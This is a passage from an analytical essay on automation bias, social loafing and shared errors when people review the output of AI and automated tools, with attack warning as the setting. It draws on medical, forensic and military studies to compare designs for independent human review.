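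*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids that problem because nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of assessments, compared with 63% without the AI. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%.

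Experience may protect analysts less when the software fails to mark something. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from Britain's national breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. In cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. They also fixed their eyes on fewer points per second, which suggests they searched less thoroughly.

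False marks had a different effect on these readers. In healthy cases that the AI marked, the median share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which the AI gave its marks suspicion scores of only 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. This was a small pilot study, and everyone read without AI first, so other changes between the two rounds could have contributed to the improvement.

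A plausible explanation is that an expert can inspect a false mark and reject it, but has no mark to inspect when the tool misses something. If this also applies to attack warning, experienced officers would be better at rejecting a false track than at noticing a missile the system had dropped.

### Physicians using language models

Recent trials show similar effects when the advice comes as text. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

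Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, they lowered scores on the flawed cases by an average of about 28 points. The physicians were free to ignore the tool, so this trial is good evidence that making a tool optional does not remove the problem.

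*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar test in which radiology residents worked from written case descriptions instead of images. They chose the right next step in 84.0% of assessments when the AI's risk estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell most among residents early in their training and was fairly stable among advanced residents.

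### Military identification and nuclear decisions

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military task. The experiment surveyed about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then usually saw a recommendation, which could be right or wrong, from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and chose whether to change their answer.

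Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving a recommendation. If half of the recommendations were wrong, as the list of experimental conditions suggests, then about half contradicted the participant's first answer. Participants may therefore have switched to the recommended answer in up to 46% of those cases.

People with a moderate background in AI changed their answers most often after seeing the algorithm's recommendation. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index, and estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for middling scores and 16% for the highest. They interpret the peak as automation bias among people who know enough to be impressed by AI but too little to recognize its limits. This may be right, but the 23% and the figures by AI background combine changes toward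 correct advice, which are desirable, with changes toward wrong advice.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for low-level military personnel on this task. That seems doubtful, because participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. People performing that close to chance have good reason to take advice, and trained officers would have less. Participants who did better in practice did change their answers slightly less often.

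Experiments on nuclear decisions are much rarer, and none has used serving warning officers as participants. One small survey experiment presented imagined nuclear crises to participants who mostly had no relevant expertise. When a supposed AI system that had been reliable so far warned of an attack, participants were much more willing to launch a preemptive strike than those without the system, even though the raw indicators pointed to low risk. Participants who had seen the system fail in an earlier crisis behaved much like those without it. The experiment did not compare the system with human advice, so it cannot separate trust in machines from trust in advisers generally. It also used language models as simulated participants, but their responses are not evidence of how officers behave. Public experiments with working intelligence analysts are scarce too.

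Real accidents provide some evidence about trained crews. In 2003, two accidents involving US Patriot air-defense batteries killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to errors in the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to automated settings. If an organization teaches every crew to rely on the automation in the same way, the training can become a shared cause of error.

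### Training, warnings and explanations

Telling people to check the machine does little. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs. Students given the ordinary instructions, which said they could verify the aid's directions against the gauges and map, followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong directions. Those told they must verify every direction followed 3.31, not a significant improvement. Displaying the word "Verify" on the screen with each direction also had no effect.

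A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. These students followed 2.59 wrong directions on average, about a third fewer than the group with ordinary instructions, but the training did not reduce omission errors. In 2010, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on automation bias and concluded that it affects both novices and experts, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's result is compatible with this, because the trained students still followed more than 40% of the wrong directions.

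The trial in Pakistan shows that physicians can still be anchored by a machine's assessment after 20 hours of training, but it had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. Exposure to realistic failures looks more promising, based on the small nuclear survey, but that exposure was a single session, and the benefit might fade after months in which the tool works well. A warning center could test this by inserting failures into simulated shifts at different intervals, including cases where the tool gives no alert.

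Explanations are often proposed as a remedy because they should let users spot faulty reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, concludes that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that this happens because checking each explanation takes effort, so people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. In attack warning, an explanation could also come from the same faulty data as the verdict. A display that gave "trajectory consistent with a submarine launch" as its reason would have looked as convincing during the simulated attack of 1979 as during a real one.

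### Recording a judgment before seeing the machine's

Another approach is to have the analyst record a provisional judgment before seeing the machine assessment, and then keep or change it. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, and Tsuchiya and Baba used it in their experiment with several AI advisers. The design prevents the machine from influencing the first judgment, which stays on record even if the analyst changes it.

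Buçinca and colleagues tested this design with 199 online workers. The task was to find the ingredient in a photographed meal with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that was lower in carbohydrates but similar in flavor. Some participants saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. As a group, these three designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with immediate display, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

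*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) tested whether it matters when specialists see an AI's assessment. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's assessment along with the image, while the others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnosis after seeing its assessment.

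Answering first neither took longer overall nor made the radiologists more accurate. The AI was better than the radiologists on average, so those who saw its assessments immediately gained slightly more from the correct ones than they lost from the incorrect ones. The order made very little difference for findings that could be life-threatening. This is somewhat encouraging for attack warning, since people may look more carefully when a mistake could be fatal, but the radiologists did not have to answer within minutes.

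Fogliato and colleagues also found that radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's assessment were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They may have felt less need for help because they had already committed to an answer. A warning center that uses this design should probably require officers to report any disagreement with the machine rather than let them resolve it privately.

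In a 2026 trial of medical diagnosis, Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 US physicians to consult a customized version of GPT-4 either before or after forming their own opinion (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The physicians who answered first scored 75% without AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points.

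Cases took an average of 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 seconds with the physician first, but the difference was not significant. After the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became significant. An extra 92 seconds is tolerable in a clinic, but in attack warning it could use up much of the time available for a decision.

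These results conflict less than they appear to. The AI in this trial scored nearly 90% alone, and the researchers did not plant errors in its advice, so following it was usually the right choice. Any design that made physicians more independent was likely to reduce accuracy somewhat. Buçinca and colleagues were mainly interested in cases where the machine is wrong, and independence helps in those cases. Recording a judgment first should reduce a, but it may also increase b.

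That trade-off can still benefit two cells that share a tool. In the earlier example, a was 50%, b was 2%, and both cells erred on 1.29% of cases. Suppose that recording a judgment first reduces a to 35% and increases b to 3%. Each cell then errs on 4.6% of cases instead of 4.4%, but the joint error falls to 0.70%. A trial that measured only individual accuracy would show the small loss but not the larger reduction in joint error. These figures are hypothetical, and none of these trials measured joint error.

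Analysts can also anchor on their own first answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 participants had answered a reasoning puzzle and the AI then disagreed. Each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the person and the AI were correct, so confident people being right more often does not fully explain it. Research summarized in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) suggests that people also tend to discount advice that is far from their first judgment, though clinicians in one study moved toward an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed. An officer who has confidently recorded "no attack" might therefore be slow to accept a correct warning.

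The machine can be anchored as well. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system together with the case. The AI had instructions to analyze the case independently, but it still seems to have copied those answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A language model in a warning system should therefore finish its assessment before it receives the officer's, because otherwise their agreement would be very weak evidence that the assessment is right.

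Attack warning presents two further difficulties. First, an alarm often calls the officer to the screen, and the alarm itself reveals the machine's conclusion. A neutral signal, such as "new data in the northern sector", would reveal less, particularly if it also sounded for harmless events. Second, if the system misses a missile, nothing prompts the officer to make an assessment. Officers would therefore have to record their own assessment of the sensor data at regular intervals, whether or not there was an alert. This would add work to every quiet shift, and no public experiment has tested whether crews would keep doing it carefully.

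### When people distrust a tool that is right

Much of this research examines people who rely too much on machines, but relying too little is also common. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access missed most of the possible gain. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports a larger benefit from access to a model in a trial of 92 physicians choosing treatments, where scores rose by 6.5 points but each case took about two minutes longer.

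Pride may partly explain why people override a machine's assessment. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which concern about how they would look to others made participants follow an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew the AI was 85% accurate, but they replaced its answers with their own, which were right only about 25% of the time. A military officer who does not want to be seen approving a machine's output automatically could make the same mistake.

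*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found across ten datasets that people who have already answered seem particularly likely to reject correct advice. Radiologists in the Dratsch experiment, by contrast, saw the suggestion before they had committed to an answer. This difference in order may partly explain why some studies find too much reliance on advice and others find too little, although the tasks and participants also differed.

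Distrust of automation can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army's Patriot, whose crews tended to trust the system, with the Navy's AEGIS, a ship-based combat system whose crews tended to rely on human judgment. In July 1988 the AEGIS cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members had reported that it was descending toward them, so a simple rule to trust people over machines would not have prevented the shootdown.

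Distrust can spread through an organization when a tool has a record of false alarms. Many radiologists had bad experiences with older detection software, and *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* notes that this could make them distrust newer AI. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which a single failure increased distrust even of a normally very reliable system. Warning officers have far more reason for doubt. Every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false, so an officer who learned only from experience would expect the next one to be false too.

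Cells that remember the same false alarms may all dismiss the same real alert. Suppose that each of two cells dismisses 40% of real alerts after a run of false alarms and 2% at other times, and that each situation applies half the time. A single cell then dismisses 21% of real alerts. If the two cells' errors were independent, both would dismiss the same real alert 4.4% of the time, but because they share a history with the tool, both do so 8% of the time.

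Adjusting the tool's alert threshold cannot reduce both misses and false alarms. The researchers who tracked the ten British mammogram readers recommended that software companies prioritize avoiding missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. But cases with four or more marks took a median of 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for those with none, and the experiment was too short to show whether readers would eventually stop paying attention to the marks. In attack warning, a lower threshold would mean that the system misses fewer missiles but gives officers more false alarms. To choose a good threshold, engineers would need to know how crews respond after months of those alarms.

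## Why a second person watching the same tool often adds little

To reduce automation bias, a warning center could put a second officer in front of the same display, so that each might catch some of the other's mistakes. Experiments on pairs mostly find a much smaller benefit than simple arithmetic would suggest, and some find no clear benefit.

### Three causes of joint error

Two analysts who use the same tool can make the same mistake for three reasons: both may follow the tool's wrong output, each may check less carefully because the other is also checking, or one may learn the other's answer and adopt it. These causes need different remedies. For example, giving one analyst a direct feed that bypasses the tool helps when the tool's label is wrong, but not if that analyst leaves the checking to the other.

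The earlier example of two aided cells shows how the three effects can add up. There, each person erred on half of the cases that the tool got wrong and on 2% of the others, or 4.4% overall. Suppose, for illustration, that having a partner makes both people less careful, which raises those two rates to 60% and 3%, and that the second person copies the first one's answer 30% of the time.

| What links the two people's errors | Both wrong |
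|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.19% |
| They share the tool | 1.3% |
| They share the tool, and each relies on the other to check | 1.9% |
| All of this, and the second sometimes copies the first | 3.1% |

If an error gets through only when both people make it, a second person whose errors were independent would eliminate about 96% of the errors a lone person makes. With all three effects present, the second person eliminates only about 30%.

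Copying does harm even without a shared tool. If two people are equally accurate, and the second copies the first in a fraction s of cases and judges independently in the rest, the correlation between their errors is exactly s.

### Pairs of students and pairs of pilots

The second experiment in Skitka's NASA report compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the simulated flight task described earlier. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring. The "pilot" also used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The "copilot" helped watch the gauges and map, but also had a sheet of two-digit multiplication problems to stand in for a real copilot's other duties.

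Across all the crews, the students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, and followed 3.25 of its six wrong directions. A second person made no significant difference to either number. If a partner had noticed unannounced events independently, and as often as a lone student did, a pair would have missed about 0.6 of the six. An improvement that large would very probably have shown up in an experiment of this size, though a gain of half an event could easily have gone undetected. The multiplication problems probably made the copilots worse monitors, but officers in a command post have other duties too.

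*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the published account, likewise reports that crews were as prone as individuals to both omission and commission errors. Only the training described earlier helped, and it reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel study with professional pilots in two-person crews. These crews made automation errors too, so the problem is not limited to students. But the study had no pilots working alone for comparison, so it cannot show how much the second pilot helped.

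### Leaving the checking to a partner

There was reason to expect the pairs to do better, because psychologists have often found that people perform familiar tasks better in the presence of others. But they have also found social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when others share responsibility for it. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen when working in groups of three as when working alone.

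Skitka did not measure how often each student checked the gauges, so the experiment could not show whether loafing was the cause. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured checking directly. Their 36 participants worked in a simulated chemical plant, where an automated system diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another. Participants could check a diagnosis by clicking to open two raw readings, but they had only a few seconds to start before the next chamber appeared, while also doing two other tasks.

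Some participants worked alone. Others believed they shared the monitoring with a partner at the next workstation and that the experimenters would evaluate only the team's result. The partners could not see each other's screens or talk, so neither could copy the other's answers. Any drop in checking therefore had to come from the belief that someone else was checking.

Participants working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while those with a partner checked 85, about a quarter fewer. At least one partner in the pair checked 125. This was not significantly more than one person working alone, but the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real gain. If both partners had checked as often as a lone participant, and independently of each other, they would have covered about 137 diagnoses, so loafing removed about half of the potential benefit.

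Pairs also lost most of their advantage over time. They were clearly ahead for roughly the first eight minutes, but after that, people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners slightly less. The session lasted only 48 minutes, while a warning shift lasts hours and may include no real alert. Warning officers also have far more at stake than students in a laboratory, which may make them more diligent.

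Asking officers whether they are loafing probably won't reveal it. Participants with a partner knew they shared responsibility for the monitoring, but they reported about as much motivation as those working alone and rated their performance about as highly.

Cymek's later paper, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), tested a remedy in two experiments. Participants who shared the task and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and their combined performance was no better than one person's. Participants who shared the task but expected feedback on their own performance checked about as carefully as people working alone, and their teams did better than individuals.

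Loafing that makes each person find 25% fewer failures can cancel most of the benefit of a partner. If someone working alone finds 80% of failures, two equally careful people with independent errors would find 96%. If loafing lowers each person's rate to 60%, together they would find 84%.

Individual feedback would be fairly easy to introduce in a warning center. The system could log which raw data each officer opened, and supervisors could insert simulated failures and tell each officer which ones they had caught. This would address loafing, but not the other two causes.

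### Sagan on adding more guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the facilities less secure through common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

A common-mode error is a single fault that can defeat every safeguard. Cymek and colleagues measured shirking, which Sagan showed can make a large enough team perform worse than one person. Suppose a lone guard detects 90% of intruders, and shirking lowers everyone's individual detection rate by 15 percentage points for each guard added. Two guards together then detect about 94%, as do three, but four detect 91% and five only 83%. In Sagan's own illustration, as Cymek and colleagues summarize it, the loss was also about 15%, and crews of two or three did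 better than one person but larger crews did worse. The turning point depends on the assumed loss, which nobody has measured in guards or warning crews.

Overcompensation happens when people take more risks because they believe extra safeguards protect them. Unlike shirking, it can affect the people who rely on the checks as well as those who do the checking. A commander who knows that two officers review every alert might accept a less reliable classifier or a shorter deadline. The second officer would then have to prevent more errors to keep the overall risk the same. None of the experiments on pairs tested this, because the tool and the deadlines were fixed.

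In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply published alongside Sagan's paper, Bunn (2004) agreed that it is wrong to treat guards like technical components that do not affect one another. He added that the same issue arises in almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

### The Mayfield fingerprint error

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2006) reports that on 19 March the FBI Laboratory identified the print as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and that agents arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian man,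 Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield was free the next day, and the FBI apologized.

Three FBI examiners and an outside expert had all identified the same wrong man. The review's chapter *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* makes it possible to separate the computer's contribution to the error from the influence of colleagues.

The first examiner marked seven features of the print and searched a database of fingerprints from more than 47 million people. The software returned the 20 closest candidates, and Mayfield ranked fourth. The positions of as many as ten features of the print on the bag, and the number of ridges between them, were generally consistent with both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's. The Inspector General called such a close resemblance between two people's fingerprints extremely unusual.

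A close resemblance between two people's fingerprints is much less surprising when it comes from a database search. Suppose that one person in 10 million has a fingerprint similar enough to a particular print to fool an expert. If detectives compare the print with that of one innocent suspect found by other means, the chance of such a resemblance is 1 in 10 million. A database of 47 million people would contain about five such prints, and the software is designed to put them at the top of the list. One fingerprint examiner told the Inspector General's office that he had encountered 25 to 30 wrong identifications during 14 years on a professional certification board, and all but one involved candidates from computer searches. This suggests that searches increase the risk, though a proper comparison would also need to count the correct identifications that came from searches.

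Soon after the error, the FBI convened a panel of seven fingerprint experts, who thought the power of the computer match had led the examiners to expect the prints to match. The Inspector General disagreed, because the software had listed 20 candidates without marking any of them as a match. The same examiner had also searched for at least seven other prints from the case without declaring a match. On this view, the software contributed to the error by selecting an exceptionally hard case, and the examiners were not simply trusting its output. The work on software diversity showed that a hard case can cause people to err together even when they judge it separately.

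Missile warning software also selects what people see. It screens many heat sources and raises an alert for those that most resemble a launch. Officers never see most harmless sources, so the false alerts they do see are likely to be unusually convincing, and every cell gets the same ones.

The candidate's print then influenced how the first examiner read the evidence. Of the 15 matching features he charted, five had no counterpart on Daoud's finger, and none of those five was among the seven he had marked before the search. The Inspector General concluded that the examiner had reasoned backward, finding details in blurred areas of the crime-scene print because they were visible in Mayfield's. This closely resembles anchoring on a machine assessment, except that the anchor was a candidate print rather than a verdict.

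The influence of colleagues is harder to establish. When the second examiner verified the match, he knew that the first had already declared it. A unit chief then reviewed the result, and later admitted that his high regard for both examiners had biased him. The expert panel thought that knowledge of the first conclusion had "tainted" both reviews.

The Inspector General found too little evidence to conclude that the first examiner's conclusion had affected the formal verification. The second examiner was a retired contractor who did not depend on the first for assignments or promotion. He waited for Mayfield's original inked prints instead of relying on a digital copy, and several colleagues said that another examiner's opinion would not sway him. But he declined to be interviewed and left no record of his reasoning, so there is little evidence either way.

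The Inspector General also gave weight to the agreement of Kenneth Moses, an outside expert whom a court had appointed to review the match independently. Moses had no reason to avoid embarrassing the FBI, so the error clearly did not require pressure from colleagues. But he knew the FBI's answer, so his agreement doesn't show that this knowledge was harmless. He later recalled that after finding eight matching features, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

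The unit's general record gives more reason for concern. Any disagreement between an examiner and a verifier had to go to a supervisor or the unit chief, who might then have to decide that one of them had made an error. The unit chief, in his post since 2001, had never had to resolve a disagreement, although his unit had completed thousands of identifications. The Inspector General suggested that examiners might be especially careful because they knew a colleague would check their work, or that verification was not working as a significant screen. A laboratory could test these explanations by slipping in some known false matches and counting how many the verifiers reject.

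The Spanish police provided a more independent check. On 13 April, more than three weeks before the arrest, they reported that their own comparison with Mayfield's prints was negative. Two days later the FBI Laboratory repeated that it was "absolutely confident", without first asking why the Spanish result was negative. The Inspector General blamed overconfidence in the laboratory's examiners and the unusual similarity of the prints. By April the examiners had also learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had once represented a convicted terrorist, which the Inspector General thought had probably made them less willing to reconsider.

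A commander could make the same mistake by assuming that three agreeing reports from one laboratory outweigh a single dissent from another. The FBI's reports all came from one search, and each later reviewer knew the earlier conclusions, so the Spanish result deserved far more weight than a simple count would give it.

### Two radiologists and one detection tool

Breast screening offers better measurements, because later tests can show whether a patient had cancer. Some screening programs have two people read each mammogram. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues reanalyzed a British study in which 50 experienced readers examined 180 cases with and without software that marks suspicious areas. On average, the software did not significantly change the readers' accuracy.

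That average combined the help readers got from correct marks with the hindrance from incorrect or missing ones. The software also tended to miss the cancers that readers missed without it, so it was least useful on the cases where they most needed help.

The researchers then had 20 readers use the software on a new set of cases that included many cancers it had missed. A comparable group read the same set without it. Readers with the software detected 61% of the cancers, and those without it detected 73%. The gap was larger for cancers where the software had placed no marks at all. Readers with the software detected 33% of these, and those without it detected 54%.

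These readers worked alone, but their results can be used to estimate how pairs would perform. The estimates assume that a patient returns for more tests if either reader asks for them, that the readers do not confer, and that the unmarked cancers are all equally difficult. Two readers without the software would both miss 21% of these cancers. Two readers with it would both miss 45%, almost the same as the 46% that one reader misses without it. On these cases, sharing the software would cancel nearly all the benefit of the second reader. In practice some cancers are harder than others, so pairs would miss somewhat more than these estimates.

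Such cancers are much rarer in ordinary screening than in the experiment. One evaluation reported that this software marked up to 90% of cancers, and its correct marks would help many pairs. Sharing the software could therefore help or hurt overall, depending on the mix of cases.

How much a second reader adds also depends on the readers' skill. In the study of 50 readers, the software mainly helped less skilled readers with easy cancers and harmed the most skilled readers on difficult ones. This harm weakens a pair because a highly skilled reader is most valuable on the difficult cancers that a partner would miss. Alberdi and colleagues suggest designing software to perform best on the cases that people find hardest, even if its average accuracy does not improve.

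A second reader can still add more than detection software does. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD can't outpoint second human reader in chest radiography* reports a Dutch study of 300 chest X-rays in which one radiologist detected 64% of lung nodules, one radiologist using detection software detected 67.8%, and two radiologists together detected 73.1%.

A second reader may add less when they know the first reader's result. Health Imaging's *Two heads not better than one* describes a lung cancer screening study of 7,557 people in which an experienced second reader saw the first reader's interpretation. Double reading did not significantly increase the number of cancers detected. The study had no second readers who were unaware of the first result, so it cannot show that this knowledge was the reason. The first readers may have missed few cancers.

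### When a rise in agreement is good news

Hospitals and military commands may notice that two people agree more often after they start using a shared tool. This could mean both have become more accurate, or that both now make the same mistakes. In the following hypothetical example, the agreement rate is the same in both situations.

| Situation | Each person's error rate | They agree | Both wrong |
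|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool, with independent errors | 10% | 82% | 1% |
| With a tool that makes both more accurate | 5% | 90.5% | 0.25% |
| With a tool that makes their errors coincide | 10% | 90.5% | 5.25% |

The tool raises agreement from 82% to 90.5% in both situations, but it cuts joint errors to a quarter in one and multiplies them by about five in the other.

To distinguish the two, an organization needs to know the correct answer to each case, what the tool displayed, and what each person concluded before they conferred. It also needs answers to the same or comparable cases from people without the tool. If people using the tool agree on wrong answers more often than people without it in the cases the tool got wrong, the tool is creating shared errors.

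Recording each person's reasons would also help. In the British mammogram data, about 13.5% of the correct decisions to recall a patient with cancer were based on an area that contained no cancer. Two readers could therefore agree on the right decision without either having found the tumor. Two warning officers could likewise report an attack while relying on different tracks, one of them false, so their reports should identify the tracks and sensors each relied on. A warning center would have to use simulated attacks and planted tool failures to measure joint errors.

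### A two-person rule in European law

Under Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, an organization may not act on a remote biometric identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Remote biometric identification systems identify people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone.

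The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027.

The word "separately" could give some protection against copying, but the article does not explicitly require the second person to be unaware of the first one's conclusion. Nor does it require either person to consult evidence beyond the match. The Act's preamble says that both people may come from the same organization, that one may be the system's operator, and that an automatic log of their separate verifications could be enough. A log of two confirmations cannot show whether the second person would have reached the same conclusion alone.

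## Keeping some reviewers blind to the machine's assessment

A second confirmation is stronger evidence if the second reviewer does not know what the machine or the first reviewer concluded. The European two-person rule does not require this, but breast-screening programs and forensic laboratories have tried several ways to do it. The shared errors that blind reviewers can catch depend on what they see in place of the machine's assessment.

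### Who sees what

| Design | What the cell sees before it reports | Shared faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Fully blind cell | A direct feed and nothing from the shared system, not even news of an alert | Fusion, classifier and display |
| Cell with raw data but no verdict | The data the tool worked on | Classifier and display |
| Cell with a different tool | The verdict of a separate classifier | Faults that only one classifier has |
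| Machine as a separate vote | Data only, for every human cell; the verdict goes straight to whoever combines the reports | Classifier faults, and human lapses that the machine does not share |

The simulated attack of November 1979 shows how the first two designs differ. A cell looking at NORAD's tracks with the labels removed would still have seen a mass attack, because the false data were in the tracks themselves, whereas a cell with only the satellite feed would have seen no launches. SAC's duty officer in June 1980 had a direct feed but was not blind, because he also saw NORAD's messages and could compare the two.

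A cell that uses a different tool keeps the benefits of automation, so it loses the least accuracy. But its analysts can anchor on their own tool's assessment, and the studies of language models suggest that a second supplier's classifier may make many of the same mistakes.

Counting the machine's verdict as a separate vote, which the analysts don't see, prevents it from anchoring them. The verdict then counts once, instead of once directly and again through each analyst it has influenced. But the analysts also get no help from the machine.

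Hiding the machine's assessment from some reviewers removes its influence on them, but some cases are hard for people and machines alike, so blind reviewers can still make errors on the same cases as the machine and one another.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

In the hybrid confirmation tree, the tie-breaking procedure described earlier, a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

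Let h be the probability that a person is right and m the probability that the machine is right. If all three judgments are independent, Berger and colleagues show that the tree's accuracy is

h·m + h²·(1−m) + (1−h)·m·h

The first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. In the second, the machine is wrong and both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong, but the machine and the tie-breaker are right. If each person is right 70% of the time and the machine is right 77% of the time, the tree is right 81% of the time.

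*Beyond AI advice*, by Berger and colleagues, compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. It used ten existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data.

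The tree was also more accurate than AI advice that came with an explanation in 11 of 16 sets of conditions, about equal in two and less accurate in three. All three losses came from a task in which people had to detect fake hotel reviews. People doing this task without help were right only 51% of the time, which is close to guessing, so they made poor tie-breakers.

The tree did better mainly because people were reluctant to accept good advice. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, people who saw its advice adopted it only 34% of the time. In the tree, the tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71% of these cases, without knowing the AI's answer.

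The results reversed when the AI was wrong. The tree was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people with AI advice, and 17 points less accurate than people with no AI. Tie-breakers rejected the wrong AI verdict only 47% of the time, whereas people who saw wrong advice that contradicted their own answer rejected it 80% of the time. The tree was still more accurate on average because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

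This weakness is built into the procedure, because both people have to be right to overrule a machine that is wrong. If each person is independently right 70% of the time, the tree is right only 49% of the time when the machine is wrong. When the machine is right, the tree fails only if both people are wrong, so it is right 91% of the time. The cases that a machine gets wrong are often hard for people too, which makes the weakness worse.

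The earlier example of attack warning can show how much this matters. Suppose the tool is wrong on 5% of all cases and each blind reviewer is wrong on 10%, though a reviewer's error rate may be higher on the cases the tool gets wrong.

| Each blind person's error rate when the tool is wrong | Tree's error rate when the tool is wrong | Tree's error rate on all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 1.9% |
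| 30% | 51% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 75% | 4.3% |

A single aided cell in that example errs on 50% of the cases the tool gets wrong and on 4.4% of all cases. The tree in the bottom row of the table has almost the same overall error rate, but it errs much more often when the tool is wrong.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to attack warning because real attacks are so rare that a classifier may be right about nearly everything it screens and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alert. A warning center that used the tree only after an alert would therefore mostly be using it where it performs worst. A rule that let either blind reviewer stop a false alarm would do better in that situation, although it would also stop more true alarms.

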